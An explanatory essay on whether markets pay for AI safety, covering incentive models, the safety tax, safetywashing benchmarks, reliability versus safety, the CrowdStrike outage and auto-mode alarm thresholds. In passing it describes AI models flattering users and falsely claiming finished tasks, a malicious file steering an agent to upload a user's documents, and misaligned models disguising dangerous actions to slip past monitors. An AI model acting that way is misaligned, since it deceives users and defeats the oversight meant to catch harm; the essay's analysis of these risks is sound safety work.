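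In its newer tests, Anthropic had another AI model check the conversations in about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, on seven of them, but was about as likely to avoid sensitive political and social questions. A general improvement in honesty can hide a decline in one part of it. In a separate test, when a user or its instructions put pressure on it, Sonnet 5.5 was more likely than Sonnet 5 to say something it believed was false.

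### Complaints and approval as safety instruments

Although complaints are good evidence that something is wrong, receiving few of them doesn't do much to show that a model is safe. The shop's customers will notice missing discounts, but rare cheating may go unnoticed for months, and wider misalignment may never appear in the work they see. People complained about GPT-4o within days because the flattery was obvious to many of them, but someone who wanted encouragement for a dangerous plan would have had less reason to complain.

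Training a model on approval scores can make flattery worse, because the scores can reward it. A thumbs-down is still useful for finding bad answers, and OpenAI noted that it usually means something went wrong. It is safer to use these ratings to choose conversations for closer review, then judge the answers with tests that do not depend on whether the user was pleased. If a new version earns more approval but also flatters users more in those tests, the flattery may explain the higher approval.

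## Which safety measures the market pays for

If companies already want a safety measure for its everyday benefits, a campaign to promote it may change nothing. Advocates might do more good by working on measures that customers will never ask for, such as training that stops a model from helping someone build a weapon. They therefore need to know how much safety companies would buy without encouragement and which harms those companies would ignore.

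### Would companies have adopted it anyway?

A firm that expects to gain from a control has a reason to adopt it without help. The Nuro engineer started building automatic approval because his colleagues hated permission requests, and nobody had to persuade him. If an advocate had promoted the idea to him, the advocate might have claimed credit for a decision he had already made.

But firms can go decades without adopting a measure that would save them money, as American airlines did with flight data monitoring, so an advocate can bring adoption forward. For the hypothetical firm in the first section, each year with the control saves other people $500,000 in expected losses, so persuading the firm to adopt it three years earlier is worth $1.5 million to those people, even if the firm would have adopted it eventually. To show that a campaign had this effect, its organisers would need adoption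 dates for similar firms that it did not reach. The trial in which free weed spray shortened Iowa farmers' decisions by about a year is a good model. The gain may be smaller for AI tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all had automatic approval in use by May 2026, so persuading one of them sooner might have brought its adoption forward by only a few months.

Advocates can also measure savings that managers have underestimated, but this only helps if the managers change their decision when they see the figures. The savings also have to be real, so the FAA contractor's unverified estimates for flight data monitoring would be weak support.

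Finally, a profitable control may provide equipment for a stricter one, as auto mode did when Anthropic strengthened its classifier against deliberate attacks. Supporting this argument requires showing that the stricter control used the equipment and would have cost more without it. The owner must also allow the new use. Most of the early American airlines limited new uses of their detailed flight data by quickly deleting it.

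### A model of the market for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, from October 2026, uses a mathematical model to estimate how much safety companies would buy for profit alone. It covers ordinary accidents such as toxic answers and bad advice, and leaves out catastrophes. One company, the provider, sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies make their decisions in this order:

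1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

At each step, every company chooses what will earn it the most, allowing for how the others will respond. AI lowers an agency's running costs, but accidents cost it money through fines and a damaged reputation. Its total cost per booking is

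*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents if nobody adds safety training. The agency adds *k* training examples. The provider supplies *n* examples that are less relevant to the agency's work, so ρ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces their effect. A higher β means accidents fall faster as training increases.

Suppose *b* is $1, ρ and β are both 0.5, and the provider supplies 100 examples, which are worth 10 of the agency's own.

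| Agency's own examples | Effective total | Accident cost per booking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0.32 |
| 15 | 25 | $0.20 |
| 90 | 100 | $0.10 |

The agency adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves, so it aims for a certain effective total. If the provider supplies more examples, the agency adds fewer, but the effective total does not fall.

In the basic version of the model, accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. Bargaining gives it only part of the gain, however. If its share is half, the fee is a flat subscription, ρ is 0.5 and the agencies still add training of their own, the provider supplies a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies make up the shortfall, so the chatbots end up just as safe, but each agency pays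 for work the provider could have done once for all of them.

### Why competition can raise safety

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole has gained nothing from the move. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than it would if all of them coordinated to maximise their joint profit. With *m* agencies, its target is higher by a factor of

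((2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ))^(1/(1 + β))

where γ measures how similar their services are, from 0 to 1. For five agencies with γ and β at 0.5, the target is 76% higher.

That comparison is with an industry that coordinates, so it doesn't show the effect of having fewer rivals. More agencies can reduce safety because each earns less and has less reason to invest. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's target by about 22%. With very many agencies, safety can rise again because the provider can sell the same safety training to all of them.

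Competition also does not guarantee enough safety for customers. The five agencies would invest slightly less in safety than is best for companies and customers together, even before counting the harm customers suffer in accidents.

### Audits, fines and subsidies in the model

A regulator could set a minimum safety level for the agencies' chatbots and audit them. This has an effect only if the minimum is higher than the agencies would choose anyway. A strict standard makes chatbots safer but reduces profits, so agencies may stop using AI. If the regulator audits the provider's model instead, the agencies cut back their own training, but the total does not fall. A standard that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market.

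Fines for accidents raise *b*, while subsidies make training cheaper. With β at 0.5, either doubling *b* or halving the agencies' training costs would raise their target by 59%. Fines reduce the companies' profits, and subsidies increase them at the taxpayer's expense. If the agencies leave all the training to the provider, the regulator would have to subsidise the provider, because a subsidy to the agencies would have no effect. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider also has no effect, because the provider recovers the cost through a higher fee.

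These results assume that the agencies are alike, that AI does not let one of them drive out the rest, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. The model also assumes that more safety training never makes the chatbot less useful, so it leaves out many of the hardest choices developers face.

### Harm to third parties

*b* includes only the costs that the companies bear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people using AI to make sexual images of someone without their consent. The victim may never have been a customer of the company that made the tool. Suppose each such image costs the company $1 and the victim $9. With β at 0.5, a fine that made the company bear the full $10 would multiply its target for safety training by 4.6.

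Lawsuits may not close the gap. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice, and that model developers, app builders and users share responsibility.

Competition can also reduce safety. A developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival. A travel agency's customers notice bad advice, but few can tell when a developer has skipped a test for a rare danger. Competition is therefore more likely to improve safety when buyers can tell that a safety measure is missing and are harmed by its absence.

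*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that developers have a financial reason not to study or publicise problems that could hurt sales or attract regulation. It cites lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. The alleged victims were users, so being a customer does not always protect people from harm.

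### The safety tax

People who work on AI safety use the term "safety tax" for the money, speed or usefulness lost in making a system safer. The usual worry is that a company with a high safety tax will lose business to one with a lower tax. A co-benefit, such as catching ordinary bugs, reduces the tax, and a large enough one leaves the company better off than it would be without the safety measure.

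An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, argues that a company can reserve expensive checks for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. If 0.1% of an AI system's actions cost 100 times as much as usual, the total cost rises by only about 10%.

This works only if the company can identify those actions accurately. If the expensive check costs 100 times as much as an action, a filter that sends 1% of actions for checking instead of 0.1% roughly doubles the total cost. In OpenAI's published example, Codex sent 7.2% of its actions to a reviewer, and at that rate the same check would make the system about eight times as expensive. A stricter filter would cost less but could miss dangerous actions, especially if a misaligned model had made them look routine.

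### Developers under outside pressure

Redwood Research studies how to prevent harm from AI models even if they are misaligned. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by Buck Shlegeris, describes a common way of thinking about the tradeoff between safety and usefulness. In this view, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Researchers can invent techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or people can persuade the developer to accept a greater loss.

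Shlegeris argues that this reasoning works when the developer, or the person negotiating with it, chooses the measures that reduce the most risk for their cost. A developer might do so if it is racing a reckless rival, or if valued employees threaten to leave unless it takes specific precautions. The reasoning works badly when the pressure comes from regulators, poorly informed staff or the public, because the developer will then choose the cheapest measures that satisfy them.

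Suppose a developer will accept a slowdown of at most 2%. It is considering two safety measures that would each slow it by 2%, so it can adopt only one. Restricting what its AI agents can do inside the company would remove 30% of the risk, but few outsiders would notice. A prominent safety pledge would remove 5% of the risk and end most of the criticism of the developer. The developer would choose the restrictions if it wanted to reduce risk and the pledge if it wanted to end the criticism.

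The opinions of people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, suggest that something similar can happen in practice. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), one said that a bad score has no clear consequences and that companies often publicise safety benchmarks for public relations. Another feared that the benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety.

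Shlegeris concludes that advocates should also consider how easily they can explain a demand, who will support it and whether outsiders can check that the developer has complied. He prefers safety techniques that still work when a developer is not very committed to them. In principle, a legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would lead developers to choose the most effective measures. But he doubts such a limit will ever work as intended, because he expects the real risk to be so high that governments would take far more drastic action if they believed it.

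### The *Safetywashing* study

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is, so a company can improve its score by building a better product and describe the result as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this problem was among the chat models of the time.

They collected the results of 26 models on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. They combined these into one capability score for each model, giving more weight to the tests that best separated strong models from weak ones. Then they compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For example, if two rankings of four models match except that two neighbouring models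 swap places, the correlation is 80%.

| What the benchmark measured | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people had written | −31.4% |
| Avoiding flattery | −66.8% |
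| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely.

The choice of measure could greatly change the result. Ren and colleagues used two scores for how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. The Brier score, which also improves when a model is right more often, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The other score, which measured only the mismatch, had a 20.1% correlation.

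The objection that a safety improvement would have happened anyway also applies to research. If models will become more truthful as developers make them more capable, safety researchers can work on problems that would otherwise persist. Researchers have also suggested looking for training methods that improve safety and capability together, which would give developers more capable models as a co-benefit.

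Developers may still work on a problem when the correlation is low, because customers want it solved. For example, customers want agents that resist an attacker's planted instructions, so developers have a reason to work on this even if greater capability does not help. A benchmark may also miss the rare cases that matter most, so a high correlation does not prove safety.

### Criticism and later tests

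A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary, pointed out that capable models are often newer and may have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. The choice of models also affects the correlation between the two. One of the researchers agreed, but defended correlations as a practical first step in working out which problems will persist as models improve.

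Another reader noted that a correlation doesn't measure the size of the improvement. If every model scores between 80% and 82%, the scores may rank the models perfectly by capability, but no company could advertise a two-point gain as a breakthrough.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, released in 2024 and 2025, and found no single relationship between capability and safety. Scores on two tests of knowledge had a 60% correlation with success at customer service tasks for a shop, a −44% correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and an 8% correlation with resisting jailbreaks. In a larger sample of about 40 models, the two safety correlations were −16% and 34%, although chance could explain the changes. Similarly capable models from different companies also differed in safety, so developers' choices may matter a good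 deal.

Their results support the warning about small samples. Among seven models, those that did better on one agent-safety benchmark tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −64%, but among 18 models the correlation was 2%.

A useless safety control can get a good benchmark score. One benchmark asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's work are safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of them are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time. Under the benchmark's formula, it would score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Used as a control, the program would block everything the agent did. No customer would pay for such an agent, but a buyer couldn't detect the problem from the score alone.

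Benchmarks also tend to focus on familiar faults. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known risks. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. On most of the others, a rude answer and instructions for a deadly attack could each count as one failure.

### Measures with little co-benefit

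Companies are least likely to pay for safety measures that help outsiders, bring customers no visible benefit and cost a lot.

| Measure | Everyday benefit to the company or its customers | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge useful for weapons from a model | Almost none, and some scientists may lose useful help | The public |
| Delaying a release to test for rare dangers | Perhaps fewer bugs, but lost sales | The public |
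| Testing for hidden aims that do not affect ordinary work | Very small | The public |
| Publishing poor safety results | Little, and they may put off customers | People who need to judge the risk |
| Keeping agents' traces for years | Small | People whose injuries come to light late |

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) looked for similar gaps in research. They reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered what the companies stood to gain from each kind of work. They found three possible gaps: deliberately creating misaligned models to study them, preventing harm from interactions between AI systems, and designing systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs of how they will behave.

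Companies sometimes do safety work that the market doesn't pay for, as Anthropic did with its study of reward hacking and wider misalignment. A developer's own concern about severe harm, or its wish to be seen as responsible, can be enough to make it adopt a measure that takes little money or effort, such as inoculation prompting. A developer that delays a major release for months could lose much of its market, so it is more likely to wait if a regulator makes its rivals wait too.

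## Where reliability and safety need different settings

A company that buys a safety control for its everyday benefits will usually adjust it to suit everyday work. That setting often helps safety too, because many faults that interrupt work can also cause serious harm. But sometimes a setting that avoids interrupting work also allows the rare action that does the most damage.

### Reliable but unsafe

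Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, considers it a basic mistake to equate safety with reliability. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she judges reliability by whether something meets its specified requirements, but defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that always meets its production targets but leaks poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe.

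Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced a false signal. Engineers expected this noise, but they had told the programmers that such a signal meant the craft had landed. The software shut off the engines too early and the craft crashed. The legs and the software did what their specifications required, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the accident.

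A system can also be safe and unreliable. Operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable by definition, but they have often prevented accidents by doing so. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators contributed to the accident by following their training. Sometimes a change that improves reliability makes accidents worse. A stronger tank bursts less often but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be greater.

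The data leak in Claude Cowork was the kind of failure Leveson describes. The sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's servers, and a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly", and fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carried the session's own credentials.

Google's reliability engineers have adopted Leveson's methods. They used to manage most services with an error budget, which is how much a service may fail before its team must act. A service with a 99.9% uptime target, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The engineers explain in an article for USENIX, a computing association, that error budgets do not suit privacy breaches or data loss, for which the budget is zero.

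The article describes a 2021 outage that began with a program for saving computing resources. The program reduced a service's quota if the service seemed to be using less than its share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a new quota from it. The system waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone. Google had paid much more attention to the program's calculations than to the figures it received.

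Google's analyses with Leveson's method typically each took a few weeks of an engineer's time, and together they found hundreds of ways that systems could fail. This safety method spread because it prevents outages, although the article is Google's own account and gives no figures for the outages avoided.

### Limits on direct access

Limits on who can change live systems help with both reliability and security. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes a project called Zero Touch Prod, in which software must make each change to a live system or check it in advance, unless an engineer uses an emergency route that leaves a record.

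Suppose an engineer wants to stop a program on a live server. She sends the command to an intermediary called a safe proxy, which records the request and checks whether she belongs to a group that may make it. Because the command is risky, someone from a second group must approve it before the proxy runs it and sends her the result. These steps can stop both a dishonest employee and an honest one who has typed the wrong server name.

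Google estimates that the project could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to slides from a Google talk at a 2019 USENIX conference, staff classified a sample of outage reports and applied the result to the rest. They concluded that the savings far exceeded the cost of adopting the system. The estimate depends on Google's own judgement of what would have happened, and combines outages the project would have prevented with those it would only have made less severe. Even so, this is a substantial reliability benefit from a control that also protects against malicious insiders.

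In *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of the book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend citing both reliability and security to persuade staff to keep careful records of access. But Google reviews those records differently for each purpose. An engineer's own team reviews emergency access, because colleagues know which commands were necessary and which need a safer alternative. A central team looks for break-ins, because an attacker who moves between teams may leave only one or two odd events in each team's records. A company that kept records only for reliability might never set up the central review.

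The safe proxy can also reduce reliability. If it fails, engineers can't use it to repair other systems, so Google runs several copies and keeps the emergency route open. Engineers may also resent the extra step.

### Failing open and failing closed

Engineers must decide what happens when a safety check stops working. A system that fails open lets work continue without the check, and one that fails closed stops the work. An electronic door lock that opens during a power cut lets people escape from a fire but may let in a thief.

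Suppose the online shop's database can't load its list of staff who may delete records. If it fails open, anyone can delete records until the list is repaired, whereas if it fails closed, nobody can, including an employee who has to remove a customer's data that day. Google calls these choices "clearly at odds" and advises each organisation to decide first on the minimum security it will never give up, then make the services that provide it reliable enough that they seldom block work. For example, a network can give security checks priority when traffic is heavy.

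Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default, which means the agent can keep running commands when the sandbox isn't working. This suits a programmer who wants to finish a job, but it is a poor choice for someone who turned the sandbox on because the agent might do something disastrous.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that systems should refuse access unless a rule permits it. People who are wrongly refused access notice and complain, but access that is wrongly allowed may go unnoticed in normal use. This difference may also explain why controls tend to become looser over time, since a team that adjusts a control in response to complaints will hear about most of its false alarms but few of its misses.

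Stopping is not always safe, however. Massacci points out in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that Saltzer and Schroeder were mainly concerned with access to information. When software controls physical objects, refusing a person's request can leave a dangerous machine running. Massacci's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings while the pilots struggled to regain control. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, attackers flooded a heating system's internet connection with traffic. The controllers kept restarting to reconnect, which eventually shut off the heating in freezing weather.

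A control that stops an AI agent halfway through a task can cause harm. Blocking the agent before it starts to move a database may be harmless, but blocking it after it has deleted the old copy and before it has finished the new one could lose the data. The control's designer therefore has to work out which state is safe at each stage of the task.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security tool that looks for signs of an attack and blocks malicious programs. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update caused Falcon to crash computers it was supposed to protect. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services.

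Falcon runs partly in the operating system's kernel, where it can observe the whole computer, block a malicious program before it runs, and load early enough to catch attacks that begin during startup. But a serious error in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

CrowdStrike also needs to respond quickly to new attacks, so it sends out small files of detection rules that change what Falcon looks for without changing its code. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm from February until July because every rule accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never had to read the missing one. One of the new rules sent out on 19 July required a specific value there. Falcon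 tried to read past the end of the list in memory and crashed the computer.

Several checks could have caught the fault.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the software | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases used a wildcard in the last field |
| Stress test | The test rule matched any value |
| Checking the new rules | The checking program assumed Falcon would supply 21 values |
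| Earlier updates | Every rule used a wildcard in the last field |

The accident only partly fits Leveson's account. The program that checked the rules worked correctly under its own assumption, and the failure came from a mismatch with another part. But Falcon also failed to check whether it was reading past the end of the list, which is an ordinary bug. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL was a similar mistake. Fuzzing is good at finding this kind of bug, and CrowdStrike fuzzed this type of rule after the outage.

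CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes (Tokar 2026, *The 21st Field*), but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found downtime at 759 American hospitals and disruptions to nearly 1,100 of their services. About 58% of these services were not clinical or could not be classified, so the count does not show how many patients were harmed.

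CrowdStrike had sent the rules to all its customers without a staged rollout, in which a small group of computers receives an update first. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But a staged rollout leaves the other 99% without the new rules for longer, when attackers may already be using the method the rules detect. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them, so a bank facing a new attack can install them at once and a hospital where an outage would be dangerous can wait.

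CrowdStrike also added a check that prevents Falcon from reading past the end of the list. This improved reliability while barely reducing security. Moving security tools out of the kernel involves a harder trade-off. Microsoft announced in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) that it would let security companies start building products that run like ordinary programs. If one of these products crashed, it would be less likely to stop the computer, but it might no longer be running to protect it. CrowdStrike wrote in 2024 that Windows still needed a lot of work before a strong security product could run entirely outside the kernel. CIO Dive later reported that everyone involved in Microsoft's project seemed to recognise how difficult it would be.

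Ten days after the outage, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again, so most customers evidently had not removed the tool. They may have thought the protection was worth the risk, but ten days was also too short for a large company to choose and install a replacement.

### An alarm threshold for auto mode

A company that knows a control's error rates can calculate the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. In Anthropic's figures for auto mode, the strict setting, which uses only the fast filter, blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. The lenient setting, which customers get, adds a second stage and blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, but it misses 17% of overeager ones.

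Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and each false alarm takes up one minute of the user's time. One minute may be an overestimate, because the agent usually tries again on its own. The last two rows of the table add the losses from false alarms to the losses from misses.

| Per 10,000 actions | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.66 | 1.7 |
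| Total cost if a miss costs 2 hours | 15.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 hours | 6,614 hours | 17,001 hours |

The strict setting causes about 809 more false alarms and prevents 1.04 more misses. It is therefore worth using only if

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm > 809 / 1.04 ≈ 778

If each false alarm takes one minute to handle, the strict setting is worthwhile when the mistake it prevents would take more than about 13 hours to repair. A programmer who mainly fears a deleted branch should therefore choose the lenient setting if a colleague can restore the branch in two hours, while a company that fears losing all its customers' records should choose the strict one.

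The two users could have the same agent, error rates and dislike of interruptions. A developer that chooses one default for everyone will probably choose the lenient setting, because far more of its customers have lost a branch than a whole database. Owners also have less reason to choose the strict setting when a miss mostly harms other people. If a miss would take up 10 hours of the owner's time and 90 hours of other people's, the owner would prefer the lenient setting, although the strict one would be better for everyone together.

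The 778 figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's test set contained only 52 overeager actions, and the difference between the two settings comes from about five of them. Sampling error alone means the true threshold could be anywhere from about 400 to 2,500. The assumed danger rate matters even more. If 100 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the threshold would fall to about 77 false alarms, and if only one were, it would rise to almost 7,800. A company that doesn't know how often its agents attempt something dangerous can't tell which setting is better, unless a miss would be trivial or ruinous.

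The calculation also assumes that people leave the control on. If the strict setting annoyed some users into switching auto mode off, all 10 of their dangerous actions would go through. If more than about 11% of users did this, the strict setting would let through more dangerous actions overall than the lenient one. This is a strong argument for the lenient default, since many Claude Code users had already turned the checks off.

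As with other burdensome checks, a company can reserve the strict setting for the riskiest commands, such as those that could destroy backups or send customers' records outside the company. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend classifying access by the damage it could do, so that deleting data gets stronger protection than reading public information.

### Accidental and deliberate failures

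These error rates describe accidents, which a company can measure by checking a sample of its agents' work. It can then fix the most common causes and expect the rate to fall. An attacker or a deceptive model may avoid whatever the company checks, so a low rate of accidental errors is weak evidence of protection against deliberate harm.

### Whether better controls lead to more autonomy

A good control may encourage people to take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers would go faster or take less care if they felt safer because of the seat belts and other safety equipment that American rules required in new cars. His statistics suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that additional pedestrian deaths had cancelled out the gain.

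Later evidence is mixed. In one study, Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, apparently because drivers with the brakes took more risks. But the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat belt laws had reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers had become more careless. This may be because drivers can feel better brakes working every day, whereas a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash. If so, controls that also catch many ordinary bugs may be more likely to make people careless, because users notice them all the time.

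Anthropic's account of its own agents resembles Peltzman's argument. The company wrote in 2026 that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Better safeguards and training had made failures less likely, but a failure could now do more damage. Anthropic also builds some controls so that people can supervise less. For example, it offers programmers a ready-made isolated environment in which Claude Code can run unattended, without asking for approval of each action.

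Giving agents wider access can leave a company with more risk than it had before it added safeguards. Suppose new safeguards cut the chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000. The company then gives its agents access to more important systems, where an accident costs $1 million instead of $50,000. Its expected loss rises from $50 to $100 per task, but someone who looked only at the accident rate would think the agents had become safer.

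The company may still be right to widen access if the agents' extra work is worth more than $50 per task. Anthropic makes this case, arguing that not using agents means giving up more as they become able to do the work of a person or a team. The decision is harder to defend if customers would bear most of the $1 million, since they get less of the benefit. In Peltzman's account, too, the drivers' extra speed harmed people outside the car.

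Anthropic's experience does not show that the safeguards caused the wider access. Its models also became much more capable during the year, so the company would have had a reason to widen their access even with the old controls. A better test would compare similar teams using the same model, some with a new control and some without, and record how much access each team gave its agents over the following months.

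This kind of trade is less dangerous when a control limits damage than when it only makes accidents rarer. For example, if an agent can read a database but not change it, a company can use the agent for many more tasks without risking losing the data, though the agent could still leak it. The protection lasts only while the company keeps the limit in place. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release, but it expected wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as safeguards improved and other organisations strengthened their defences.
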